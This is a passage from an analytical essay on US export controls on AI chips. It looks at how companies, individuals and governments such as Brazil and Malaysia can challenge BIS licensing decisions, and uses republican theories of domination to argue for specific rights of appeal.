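The rule's timing suggests political motives as well. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over his ties to one of its former executives. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after press accounts that it had ignored smuggling. The rule came out as Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping, and Reuters noted that Trump often threatens China over technology before such meetings.

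But officials were already working on the rule before that week. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that they might show the industry a draft as early as September. Most likely, evidence of renting and smuggling led to the rule, and the scandal or the summit affected its timing. Neither explains every term. The published evidence is mainly about Malaysia and Singapore, yet BIS's summary gives Brazil the same label without separate evidence, and Brazil would have good reason to ask for some.

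The record is useful to a buyer planning a data centre even if the buyer agrees with Carter and Kramer that only the risk of interference matters. Malaysia's position changed three times in 22 months, once in its favour, which suggests that a ten-year plan based on today's licensing terms will probably be wrong. None of the changes cut off Malaysia's chips altogether, so the record cannot be used to estimate the yearly chance of a complete cut-off.

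## How can an affected party challenge a decision today?

How a party can challenge a decision depends on who it is. BIS might refuse a licence for 2,000 processors that a Malaysian hosting company has ordered. A doctor in Canada might lose an AI model her clinic relies on, as users of Anthropic's two strongest models did in June 2026. Brazil's government is planning a public supercomputer, and since November 2026 it may need American licences for the chips. Of the three, the company has the most formal procedure open to it and the doctor has almost none.

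### Commenting on a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect. The Act also lets people harmed by a decision ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges use "arbitrary" more narrowly than republican theorists do. They ask whether officials considered the relevant evidence and explained their decision sensibly, not whether the people affected had any control over it. The test would still help a country that BIS had labelled a smuggling risk without separate evidence.

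Brazil can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a U.S. export control decision, because Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the Act's provisions on rule-making and judicial review. The president must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress of proposed changes in advance and explain the reasons, but foreign governments have no right to such notice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still choose to invite comments. It cited the exemption and did not invite any on the H200 rule of January 2026, and it invited comments on the November 2026 rule only after putting it into force. Anyone, including Brazil's science ministry and the Canadian doctor, can comment on that rule until 19 January 2027, but no law obliges BIS to change anything in response. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need a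 licence by 17 February, 29 days after comments close. Since a licence can take 90 days, an operator that waited to see whether BIS softened the rule in response to comments would probably miss the deadline.

Public comments can have some effect. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was adding procedures for checking customers because members of the public had asked for them. BIS received 15 comments on that rule. But the procedures were meant to help chip foundries and packaging companies comply with controls BIS had already chosen. Persuading BIS to drop a control is likely to be much harder.

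### An appeal to the head of the same office

The Malaysian company is better placed, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must explain a refusal. Its *§ 750.6 Denial of license applications* requires officials to write to the applicant, usually the exporter, within five days of deciding to refuse. The letter must give the legal basis, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to reply. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter unless BIS announces a change of mind.

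How much a reply helps depends on the reason for the refusal. If BIS had confused the company with another of a similar name, the exporter could correct the mistake by sending the company's registration papers. If the refusal rested on a classified report about one of the company's customers, the letter might say little more than that the sale was a security risk, and the exporter would have to guess what to answer.

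After a final refusal, an affected party has another 45 days to appeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 756* allows an appeal by anyone "directly and adversely affected", which on its ordinary meaning should include the company that wanted the chips. But the appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, or to an official the Under Secretary chooses. The company can ask for an informal hearing, normally in Washington, but has no right to one. The Under Secretary must give a written decision with reasons, and that decision is final.

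The procedure is also slow for a market that moves this fast. An application can take 90 days, the letter another 5, the refusal 45 more to become final, and the appeal a further 45 to file:

90 + 5 + 45 + 45 = 185 days

The Under Secretary then need only decide "within a reasonable time". If world computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have risen by about 80% before the Under Secretary began work on an appeal filed on the last day allowed. An appeal doesn't suspend the original decision unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. If BIS had revoked a licence, deliveries would normally stop during the appeal.

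Part 756 does not require BIS to publish or count its appeal decisions, so a company may be unable to find out how often appeals succeed. A low success rate would also be hard to interpret, because BIS might correct its most obvious mistakes in the 45 days before a refusal becomes final.

Brazil can't appeal against the November rule, because Part 756 excludes appeals against regulations. Its supercomputing laboratory could appeal if BIS refused a particular shipment. The doctor would first have to show that an order addressed to Anthropic affected her directly. In any case, the models were back in less than three weeks, before the deadline for filing an appeal.

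### Getting off the Entity List

A licence refusal blocks one sale, but being put on the Entity List can cut a company off from almost every American supplier. In November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six affiliated companies to the list over suspected smuggling, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia then ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with any of the seven companies. A hosting company treated this way would lose its premises and customers as well as its chips.

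The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives the decision to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed even if all the others want it removed. The other departments can take the matter to a higher committee and eventually to the president, but the company cannot.

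The difference between a majority vote and a unanimous one is large. Suppose new evidence has cleared a company and each of the five departments is 80% likely to accept the evidence, independently of the others. The chance that at least three accept it is about 94%, but the chance that all five do is only 33%. Real departments talk to each other, so their votes are not independent, but a unanimity rule still gives the most suspicious department a great deal of power.

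Since 2008, the regulations have explicitly given listed parties the right to request removal. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating a request, unless all members agree to wait. The reply to the party states the committee's decision and that it is final. It need not include reasons, and Part 756 rules out an appeal.

There is a good argument for making removal harder than listing. A company that smuggles chips can change its directors and tidy its records, and trusting it too early may do much more harm than leaving an innocent company on the list for another year. This justifies demanding strong evidence, but it doesn't explain why a company that provides too little shouldn't be told what was missing, at least when that information isn't classified.

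Companies can get off the list. The United States listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because its products had helped Egypt's government monitor and censor the internet. It removed the company that October, after Sandvine changed its business and left dozens of countries. Sandvine succeeded by doing what the US government wanted, but a company that had done nothing wrong would have no such reforms to offer.

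### What American courts can do

In July 2020 the United States put Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in Xinjiang owned by a Hong Kong clothing group, on the Entity List over allegations of forced labour. The company denied them and sued. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend the listing. Because listings are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, the mill could not ask the judges to assess the strength of the evidence and had to argue that officials had clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The judges thought this argument was likely to fail, because the statute lets officials list companies on foreign policy grounds and human rights are part of foreign policy.

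The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi did much better in a case where the Act did apply. In January 2021 the US Defense Department named it as a Chinese military company, which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and an award its founder had received from the Chinese state. A federal judge found this inadequate and blocked the designation in March, and by May the department had agreed to withdraw it. Foreign companies don't always win such cases (the drone maker DJI lost one in 2025), but they can make a department defend its evidence before an independent judge, which the hosting company could not do with BIS.

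Even where a court can review an export decision, the foreign party may not see the whole case against it. Part 756 lets BIS show classified evidence to the judge alone. This protects informants and intelligence methods, but it means the company cannot point out, for example, that an informant works for one of its competitors.

The exemption does not bar constitutional claims, but they are of little use to foreigners abroad. In a 2020 case about American aid to health charities, the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A foreign company with property or a substantial presence in the United States may have a right to fair procedure, so a firm with an office in California could be in a stronger position than one that operates only in Malaysia.

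The Canadian doctor's case could depend on whether the doctor lives in the United States or abroad. In September 2020, American users of the Chinese messaging app WeChat persuaded a federal judge to block Commerce Department restrictions that would have made the app largely unusable in the United States. The judge thought they had raised serious questions about free speech. The restrictions came under an emergency-powers law rather than the export-control statute, but the case shows that ordinary users who lose a service can sometimes win. A Canadian living in Boston could have tried a similar argument against the Anthropic order, which also covered foreigners in the United States, but one in Toronto who lost the same model would have had no constitutional right to rely on.

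### A complaint at the World Trade Organization

Unlike the company and the doctor, Brazil can bring a dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), because only governments can do so. WTO members have promised not to restrict exports by quota or licence, with some exceptions, and to treat exports to all members alike. A licence requirement that applies to Brazil but not to most other members looks like a breach of both promises.

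China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (DS615) in December 2022, two months after the United States introduced its first broad export controls on AI chips. A complaint begins with consultations between the two states. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complaining state can ask for a panel of independent experts to rule on it. By mid-2025 China hadn't asked for one.

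The main obstacle is the national security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in goods meant to supply a military establishment. The United States holds that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies, and that a panel cannot review that judgment.

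WTO panels have held that they can review a state's claim that national security justifies a trade restriction. In a 2019 dispute about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency really existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to it. Russia won on that test, which suggests that review poses little risk to a state with a genuine security problem. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. If a panel ever examined the chip controls, the United States would have a reasonable argument about sales to Chinese companies that work with the army, but it would find it harder to show that chips for a public supercomputer in Brazil supplied a military establishment.

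A WTO ruling might still achieve nothing. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A panel report does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so the losing state can block it by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023 with the steel and aluminium reports, nearly five years after China began its case. China, Brazil, Singapore and other members have agreed on a substitute appeal procedure, but the United States has not joined.

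Even a binding WTO ruling in Brazil's favour would give it only a limited remedy. The United States would have to change its rule or face authorised trade retaliation, but WTO rulings do not normally compensate companies for past losses, such as those of a Brazilian laboratory that had waited four years for its processors.

### Asking Washington directly

With no useful court to turn to, the five countries named in the November rule have relied on diplomacy. None of their public responses up to 1 December openly demanded removal from the list.

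Two Singapore ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with US authorities and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for Singapore's companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). This amounts to asking for better treatment under the rule. Ang reports that a Thai vice minister said Thailand was "prepared" and would examine data centres more closely, while Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Indonesia had already helped with enforcement earlier in the year, when its officials raided the local office of a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested.

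Brazil's government was also assessing the rule's impact. The new licence requirement makes no distinction between public and private buyers, so it would cover processors for the planned supercomputer, which will cost about a billion reais and may need thousands of them. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the rule identifies no Brazilian company that diverted chips. Brazil can ask BIS what evidence it has, but BIS does not have to answer.

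On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government was still waiting for Washington to officially communicate the requirements. Two weeks later the minister told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule because it did not know who was importing the chips, and that it had asked the United States for a list. Because BIS has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, Malaysia needs US help to avoid a penalty.

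Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more combative, telling parliament on 1 December that he had raised Malaysia's position with President Trump, the secretary of state and the US trade representative. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but refused to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The condition covers the output of Malaysian factories, so it goes beyond the licences that data centres need. He did not expect it to cause trouble, "because we have no other choice" if the industry is to advance.

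Malaysia does better on Pettit's straight-talk test than might be expected, since its prime minister could refuse an American demand in public. But he refused only future restrictions and accepted the ones already proposed. His refusal is evidence that Malaysia has some bargaining power, which it owes partly to the American companies that have invested there. The remark about having no choice fits a government that Pettit would call dominated, although politicians also say such things to excuse decisions they were happy to make.

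Diplomacy can work when a state has something to offer. In November 2023 the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List as part of a deal on fentanyl trafficking. It had listed the institute in 2020 over alleged abuses in Xinjiang, and the deal did not resolve those allegations. A state that succeeds this way has no protection the next time, when it may have less to trade. A state with a weak case could also get what it wants before one with a strong case and nothing to offer.

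### Voters, Congress and companies

BIS answers to people within the United States. American voters can replace the president, Congress can rewrite the export-control statute, and companies can lobby or sue. These checks sometimes help foreign buyers, as when American companies sided with them against the country quotas.

But a foreign buyer benefits only when its interests match those of some American group, and political pressure over chips often works against foreign buyers. When BIS published the November rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, welcomed it as "an important step" in a statement headed *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A hospital in Malaysia or a laboratory in Brazil has no vote in his district, so he had no reason to speak for either.

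Companies are unreliable allies too. Nvidia wants to sell chips almost everywhere, so it will often oppose the same restrictions as its foreign customers. An American cloud company may not, because the exemption for US-owned companies gives it an advantage over local competitors in the five countries. Morrison Foerster advises companies affected by the rule to consider raising concerns with officials directly or through trade associations. A large foreign operator could do that, but its users would have to hope it raised their concerns as well as its own.

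In the table below, a route counts as letting the affected party change a decision only if someone independent of the officials who made it can overrule them. If those officials or their superiors are free to refuse, the route counts only as letting the party speak, even though the party may sometimes persuade them.

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Change the decision, or only speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
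| Comment on a rule | Anyone, if BIS invites comments | BIS | Only speak |
| Reply to a planned refusal | The licence applicant | BIS | Only speak, but BIS must give reasons |
| Licence appeal | Anyone directly and adversely affected | The head of BIS or a delegate | Only speak, but the reply must give reasons |
| Entity List removal request | The listed party | A committee of departments, unanimously | Only speak, with no right to reasons |
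| US court | Parties with a claim the court will hear | Independent judges | Change it, but on very narrow grounds |
| WTO complaint | Member governments | An independent panel | Change it in principle; the United States can block the ruling |
| Diplomacy | Governments | The White House and US departments | Only speak, unless the government has something to trade |

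## Whose domination counts, and can oversight reduce it?

Brazil and Malaysia hold contested elections, so their governments can claim to speak for their people when they object to an American chip rule. Many of the governments that most worry supplier states have a weaker claim, because their people cannot vote them out. Republican theorists disagree about whether such a government can complain of domination at all. These theorists also have their own reason to want some oversight of compute, since a government with enough chips might use them to dominate its citizens.

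### Governments that do not represent their people

Pettit argues that only a representative state has a claim to non-domination in its own right. The people of such a state control it through elections, contestation and other ways of holding officials to account. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) sets out Pettit's view and then challenges it. For Pettit, a state that oppresses its people or cannot provide basic services has no such claim. Other states should care about its people, not its independence, and he writes that treating an oppressive state's freedom from outside control as an ideal "would be madness". He still accepts that every people has a claim against outside domination, whoever governs it. In his view, an unelected government may also count as representative if it is competent and not oppressive, because its conduct is a fair sign of what its people want.

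Gädeke replies that outsiders can't dominate a state without dominating its people. Some choices are open only to a group. An orchestra can choose to play Mahler's Fifth Symphony and a state can choose to provide free health care, but no violinist or voter can make such a choice alone. An outsider who controls such a choice dominates the members in what they do together, even if it never interferes with them individually. She argues that this holds even under a dictatorship, where people have little say in the government's decisions but keep a "constitutive power", the ability to take over the state's institutions and make them answer to the public.

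She imagines a small country, A, ruled by a brutal dictator and dominated by a much stronger neighbour, B. Rebels overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free state, but B is as strong as ever, so they can build only what B will tolerate. B's power limited what A's people could achieve before the revolution as well as after it.

A political prisoner in A might answer that the dictator is the problem and that B's control can be dealt with later. That is fair while the dictator is secure, but less convincing where B's control is likely to outlast him, as a country's dependence on foreign chips easily could.

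### A democracy, an autocracy and China

Both philosophers would accept some complaints from the democratic buyer with the hospital data centre, but not all. In his 2016 paper, Pettit does not count oppressing one's own people among the sovereign liberties that outsiders must leave alone. If the licence forbade the government to use the processors to track journalists, the buyer would lose nothing it had a claim to. The buyer could still object if the supplier alone decided what counted as tracking a journalist.

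The buyer might be a monarchy that runs good hospitals, allows no opposition parties and holds few political prisoners. Pettit could count it as representative. If the king began jailing critics by the thousand, the state would lose its claim. The supplier's licensing office would probably have to decide when that had happened, so it would be judging other countries' constitutions as well as their data centres. The American country tiers of January 2025 put Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen, which is a reason to doubt the office's judgement.

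Gädeke avoids this difficulty by giving every state the claim. She also points out that a government that shuts its people out of politics may still act for them in other ways, such as by enforcing contracts and keeping the currency stable. If a supplier cut off the monarchy's weather service, farmers would suffer well before the king did. Pettit sees practical advantages in treating such states as legitimate. The states may come under pressure to practise at home what they have endorsed abroad, and their citizens gain outside bodies to appeal to. Gädeke doesn't want the claim to rest on these advantages, because a powerful state could then suspend it when they seemed to run out.

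China has no competitive national elections, and its mass detention of Uyghurs makes it hard to call its government non-oppressive. On Pettit's view, the government therefore can't complain of American chip controls in its own name, although the Chinese people may have a complaint. American rules don't separate the two well, since a children's hospital in Chengdu needs a licence for advanced processors just as a police bureau does. If a popular movement gave China an elected government next year, the controls would stay until Washington chose to lift them, and the new government would be in much the same position as Gädeke's rebels.

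It is less clear how far the United States dominates China, because China has some means of retaliating. It refines most of the world's rare-earth metals. In October 2025 Beijing announced export controls on rare earths that applied to goods made abroad. It suspended them the next month in a truce with Washington, which suspended its own rule on the affiliates of listed companies. Beijing has no vote on American rules, but it can do economic harm in return, which Brazil can't. This makes China one of the best-protected buyers, although its claim is one of the weakest on Pettit's view.

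### Domination without a master

Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, whether that agent is a person, a company or a state. In *Domination and Global Political Justice*, Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore hold that structures can also dominate people, through the overlapping and perhaps unintended effects of many agents' actions.

The chip market could restrict a poor country's choices without anyone planning it. If the United States repealed its controls tomorrow, dozens of governments would still be bidding for processors against the largest technology companies, and a poor country might wait years for its order. Each government that bought Nvidia processors would give programmers another reason to write software for Nvidia, which would make rival chips harder to sell. Nobody would be ready to punish the poor country's parliament, but the parliament might have no more choice than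 it had under the controls.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit accepts that structures can dominate people, but only in a secondary sense. Poverty, sexist norms and rules that favour employers in bargaining matter because they more or less ensure that some people will come under others' control. He does not count a structure as dominating if it limits people without giving anyone control over them. He argues that if every impersonal constraint were objectionable, people ought to take charge of each unplanned change in their language, as the Académie française tries to do.

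The comparison is a little unfair, because a shift in grammar doesn't deprive anyone of a hospital. But Pettit's narrower usage preserves a useful distinction between a buyer stuck in a queue, who needs more chips or a fairer queue, and a buyer subject to a licensing office's discretion, who needs a check on the office. Pettit and his critics also differ less in practice than they seem to, because he writes in the 2016 paper that ending domination by an agent often means starting with the structure behind it. For chips, that could mean developing other sources of supply.

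Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate*, gives structure a larger role. Many republicans, including Pettit, are inclined to say that a mugger with a gun dominates his victim in the park. Gädeke thinks this verdict comes from looking only at the interaction between the two. A mugger's power ends with the encounter. A dock strike that held up a buyer's processors for a week would be similar, whereas law, scarcity and the buyer's own dependence keep a supplier state's power in place year after year. The charge of domination against supplier states therefore stands on her account, although the mugger does not dominate his victim. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that some of Kolodny's objections to republicans lose their force if domination is structural in this way.

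### The republican case for oversight

If no state controlled chip sales, the richest buyers would get the most chips, and some would use them to dominate other people.

The most serious danger is to a government's own citizens. Rulers have usually needed thousands of officers and informers to watch a population, and some of those people refuse orders or change sides. A government with enough processors might read every private message and pick out the organisers of a protest before it began. Gädeke holds that people in an unrepresentative state keep minimal control over it because they can still protest, and she objects to foreign lenders who weaken that control by dictating reforms. Domestic surveillance could weaken it far more, or even destroy it. She does not discuss chips, but her argument gives republicans a reason to deny some chips to some governments.

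A company could dominate a state as well. An AI company whose machines ran a country's tax office and hospitals could threaten its government much more seriously than a manufacturer that hints at moving abroad. A small government might be unable to resist without help from the state that licensed the company's chips.

Third countries may face dangers they never accepted. If a careless laboratory trained a model that helped someone make a pathogen, neighbouring countries would be harmed but not dominated, since the laboratory had no wish to control them. If a government kept such a model as a threat, it would dominate its neighbours as well as endanger them. Pettit's sovereign liberties do not cover either kind of conduct, even when the state buying the chips is a democracy.

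Pettit goes further for states that don't represent their people. Gädeke quotes him as willing to "applaud certain exercises of dominating control over illegitimate states", and says he would extend this to states that dominate people abroad. Laborde and Ronzoni also accept that, in exceptional cases, outsiders may have to breach a state's basic non-domination to reduce domination overall. But in the 2016 paper, Pettit supports protecting people from their own state only "when collateral costs allow". He also wants the protection to aim at getting that state working properly again, so chip controls that simply kept a country weak would not qualify.

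### What a supplier would have to show

A supplier could easily abuse this argument by describing almost any refusal as protecting somebody. These philosophers' arguments suggest four conditions for chip controls, though none of them wrote a test for such controls.

The supplier should be able to name a specific threat, not just apply a general label like the one BIS gave Brazil. An interior ministry's tender for a system to read private messages would be specific enough, because it identifies the user, the use and the people in danger.

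It should also show that the control is necessary, which means that the harm would probably happen without it and probably won't happen with it. Better algorithms make this harder to show over time. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, a system that takes 4,000 processors to train today will need far fewer in two years:

4,000 ÷ 2³ = 500 processors

A ministry that can't import 4,000 processors openly may well be able to smuggle in 500. The refusal would still delay the ministry by two years, which could matter a great deal to the opposition. After that, the refusal should lapse unless the supplier can give new reasons.

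A supplier should use the least dominating means that would work. Refusing one order does less damage than blocking a whole country, and a published limit leaves officials less discretion than a licence they can revoke at will. A remote shut-off switch is normally worse than either, unless it is the only way to make a sale safe. Pettit adds a reason to act with other states when relieving oppression: people protected by a single benefactor may come to depend on its goodwill.

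Finally, the limit should bind the supplier's own companies and agencies. A model that could help make a pathogen is as dangerous in California as in São Paulo. But American export licensing does not stop a domestic developer from training one, and the November rule exempts American-owned companies in the five countries it names. If American companies are easier to prosecute, the limit can be enforced on them differently, but it should still apply to them. A supplier that refuses chips for mass surveillance abroad also has to forbid its own police and intelligence services from using chips for that purpose.

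By these standards, the strongest part of the November rule is its limits on large rentals to Chinese companies, and the weakest is its treatment of Brazil. BIS had evidence that the large rentals were happening, and it set a numerical threshold for them.

### Freeing people or changing their master

Suppose an autocracy of ten million people places two orders, each for 4,000 processors. The interior ministry wants to build a system for reading people's messages, and the health ministry wants a hospital data centre. Several supplier states jointly refuse the interior ministry's order under a published ban on equipment for mass surveillance. The ban also applies to their own police. They approve the hospital order. The refusal expires after two years unless they renew it and give reasons.

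Citizens keep some ability to organise without the government watching. The supplier states gain little power, because the ban covers only one use and gives them no control over the hospitals. The government might divert the hospitals' processors to the police. Inspections would make this harder, though they would also let the suppliers see more of what the country does. Even so, total domination probably falls substantially.

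In a second case, a democracy of two million people runs its tax office and hospitals on an American cloud company's machines. Parliament plans a tax on digital services, and the company hints that it will close its local data centre. The government asks the supplier state for help. The supplier amends the company's chip licence so that the company can't withdraw its services without official approval.

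The company can no longer withdraw without the supplier state's approval, but the supplier can give that approval whenever it likes, and it dislikes the tax too. (In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes with tariffs and restrictions on American chips.) Parliament drops the tax, as it would have done for the company. It may even be worse off than before, because it could have looked for another cloud company but can't easily find another supplier state. A fixed rule requiring two years' notice of any withdrawal would have protected parliament without giving the company's power to the supplier.

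### Minimising domination or respecting claims

Oversight can also free some people by placing others under the supplier's power. Suppose the autocracy and the democracy share a regional data centre, which the autocracy's police use to watch citizens and the democracy's hospitals also rely on. If the supplier put the whole centre under remote control, it could stop the surveillance for two years, after which the police could manage with fewer processors from elsewhere. But for ten years, the supplier could switch off the processors that the hospitals use.

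One way to judge the plan is to add up domination and choose whatever makes the total smallest:

10 million people × 2 years = 20 million person-years of domination removed

2 million people × 10 years = 20 million person-years of domination added

The plan breaks even. If the police needed three years to find a substitute, the plan would remove 30 million person-years of domination and the supplier should go ahead. The sum counts a year under a secret police force as no worse than a year under a foreign switch, which is absurd but hard to correct. Pettit lists several ways in which domination varies, including how lasting the power is, what kind of interference it allows and how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to use. A supplier would have to weigh all of them for two very different populations.

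The other approach is to ask what each party can claim against whoever has power over it. The democracy's citizens did nothing to the autocracy's dissidents, and they could fairly say that other people's gain doesn't cancel their complaint. Pettit leans towards the first approach. His 1997 book treats non-domination as a goal to promote, which can justify accepting some domination to prevent more. A theory that never allowed such trade-offs would also be hard to accept, since we would have to tell ten million people that they must live under surveillance because the only remedy would wrong someone else.

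Gädeke objects that somebody has to estimate the gains and losses, and the powerful state itself is most likely to do it. In the shared data centre, the decision depends on whether the police need two years or three. If the supplier settles that question alone, Gädeke would say that it already dominates everyone concerned, however careful its estimate. She also warns that outside power can strengthen the local elites who oppress people, so the gains may be smaller than the supplier expects.

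She separates justifying interference from justifying domination. Interference is a particular act, such as refusing the interior ministry's order, and it can be justified if common institutions check whoever carries it out. Domination is a lasting relation, and she thinks no good purpose can make it acceptable. Evidence against an interior ministry can therefore support refusing its chip order without supporting open-ended power over the hospitals next door.

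A supplier would reply that it needs some lasting power, because nobody knows which ministry will place the next dangerous order. This is right, and Gädeke could accept a lasting power controlled by common institutions, but states have not built such institutions for chips. For now, a supplier with good evidence of planned mass surveillance has to act on its own judgement or let the order through. A republican can reasonably want it to act, but should still count the supplier's unchecked power as a wrong to the people under it.

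## What rights of objection and appeal would be needed?

A supplier state that refuses a chip order because it judges the order dangerous could still let someone else review that judgement. Republican theorists describe how such checks give people control over power. The closest working example is the United Nations' review for people on its list of suspected members and supporters of al-Qaida and Islamic State.

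### The people as editor

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, describes a democratic people as both author and editor of what its government does. The people act as author when they elect representatives who put forward policies, and as editor when individuals or groups challenge a particular decision before someone impartial, "with some prospect of success".

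Elections help a government find policies that would serve everyone, but they are poor at stopping policies that serve only a majority or a well-connected few. Contestation is meant to stop those policies. Challengers argue that a decision lacks support from what Pettit calls public reasons, the considerations that everyone accepts as relevant even if they weigh them differently. Among states, the risk that processors will reach a weapons programme is probably a public reason for refusing a sale, but a supplier's wish to keep foreign AI companies small is not, because no buyer would accept it as relevant.

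A supplier can control a buyer by refusing or restricting licences (interference) and by making the buyer hold back to avoid trouble (inhibition). It also has some control over what it allows, since it could have stepped in (invigilation). A right of appeal would give the buyer some control in return. An official who expects a tribunal to read the file will think harder before refusing a licence on the basis of one weak report. An appeal system might therefore hear few appeals because it works well, though a useless one might also hear few.

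Buyers could still only contest the supplier government's decisions, because they have no vote for that government. Pettit thinks the lack of elections matters less in international bodies than at home, because governments choose to join these bodies and can set their mandates. He says the conditions for contestation can hold in any international institution that no country or group of countries dominates. BIS, however, is an agency of one country, and no buyer set its mandate. Buyers need to be able to challenge the standards as well as individual refusals, because an appeal against a refusal could show that an official had misapplied a standard but not that the standard was unfair.

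### The minimum rights

Pettit sets three preconditions for contestation by argument. People need a shared stock of public reasons. They need to see what the government is doing and how it justifies it. And they need to trust that whoever hears a challenge will be impartial. He doesn't turn these into a list of rights for export licensing, and he thinks evidence should settle the details of any institution. Applied to a licensing dispute, his conditions seem to require at least these seven rights:

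1. Notice: the supplier tells the affected parties about a decision, before it takes effect if possible, and explains how to challenge it.
2. Reasons: the supplier states which published standard it applied and what facts it relied on.
3. Evidence: the parties see the evidence, or its substance if some of it has to stay secret.
4. A hearing: the parties can answer the case against them and offer evidence of their own.
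5. An independent decision-maker: the supplier cannot choose, pay or dismiss the people who decide.
6. A deadline: the decision comes while the chips are still worth having.
7. A binding remedy: if the buyer wins, the supplier has to change its decision.

Most of these rights are ordinary inside a democracy. Pettit (2024) includes an independent judiciary and a duty on executive agencies to justify themselves among the standard devices for disciplining a government, and treats freedom of information as a precondition of contestation. The last two rights follow from the requirement that a challenge have some prospect of success. A buyer has exercised no control if it wins only after four years or if the supplier may ignore the ruling.

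The duty to give reasons is harder to meet when a committee decides, because majority votes on linked questions can contradict one another even if each voter is consistent. Pettit shows this with an example of three voters. Something similar could happen with a chip licence. Suppose three departments agree that they should refuse an order if the chips would be diverted or would help a hostile army.

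| Department | Would the chips be diverted? | Would they help a hostile army? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The committee refuses the order by two votes to one, although a majority rejects each ground for refusing it. If the refusal letter listed both grounds, the buyer would have to answer two charges that most of the committee didn't believe. A majority should have to agree on at least one ground before the committee can refuse an order.

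Independence matters most where politicians would be tempted to decide for the wrong reasons. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that taking some decisions out of politicians' hands is compatible with democracy. His 2002 examples include interest rates and electoral boundaries, which elected politicians might set to suit themselves. Chip licences create a similar temptation, since a government can trade them for revenue or foreign policy favours. Impartiality may also help losers to accept a result. Pettit cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people's contentment with a ruling depends on whether they think the process was impartial, not on whether they like the result. Tyler studied people, however, and governments may be less willing to accept rulings against them.

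Other republicans distrust independent panels. Richard Bellamy would leave the last word to elected legislatures, but that would do little for foreign buyers, who do not elect them. John McCormick objects that Pettit's form of contestation gives power to judges and officials, who mostly come from the elite. That objection would fairly apply to a panel of trade lawyers from rich countries. A chip panel should therefore include members from buyer states, serve fixed terms and publish its reasons. It should be able to overturn or narrow restrictions, but not impose new ones.

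### Who could bring a case

In Pettit's scheme, the right to contest belongs to individuals as well as to the people as a whole. He expects national governments and campaigning organisations to raise many of the challenges to international bodies, and he also wants channels for individuals, groups and companies.

States are best placed to challenge a general rule. Brazil's government could ask a panel to examine the evidence for calling the country a diversion risk, which no single laboratory could easily do. Companies and public bodies should be able to challenge decisions about their own licences without their government's help, because the government may want other favours from the supplier or may dislike the company.

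It is harder to give individuals a right of appeal. Thousands of patients might depend on a hospital data centre, and a tribunal can't hear them all about each chip delivery. It could let patients bring a joint claim when they are about to lose something they already rely on, such as a working diagnostic service, and leave claims about future deliveries to the hospital. People in an unrepresentative state have a greater need for joint claims, because their government may not care about their loss.

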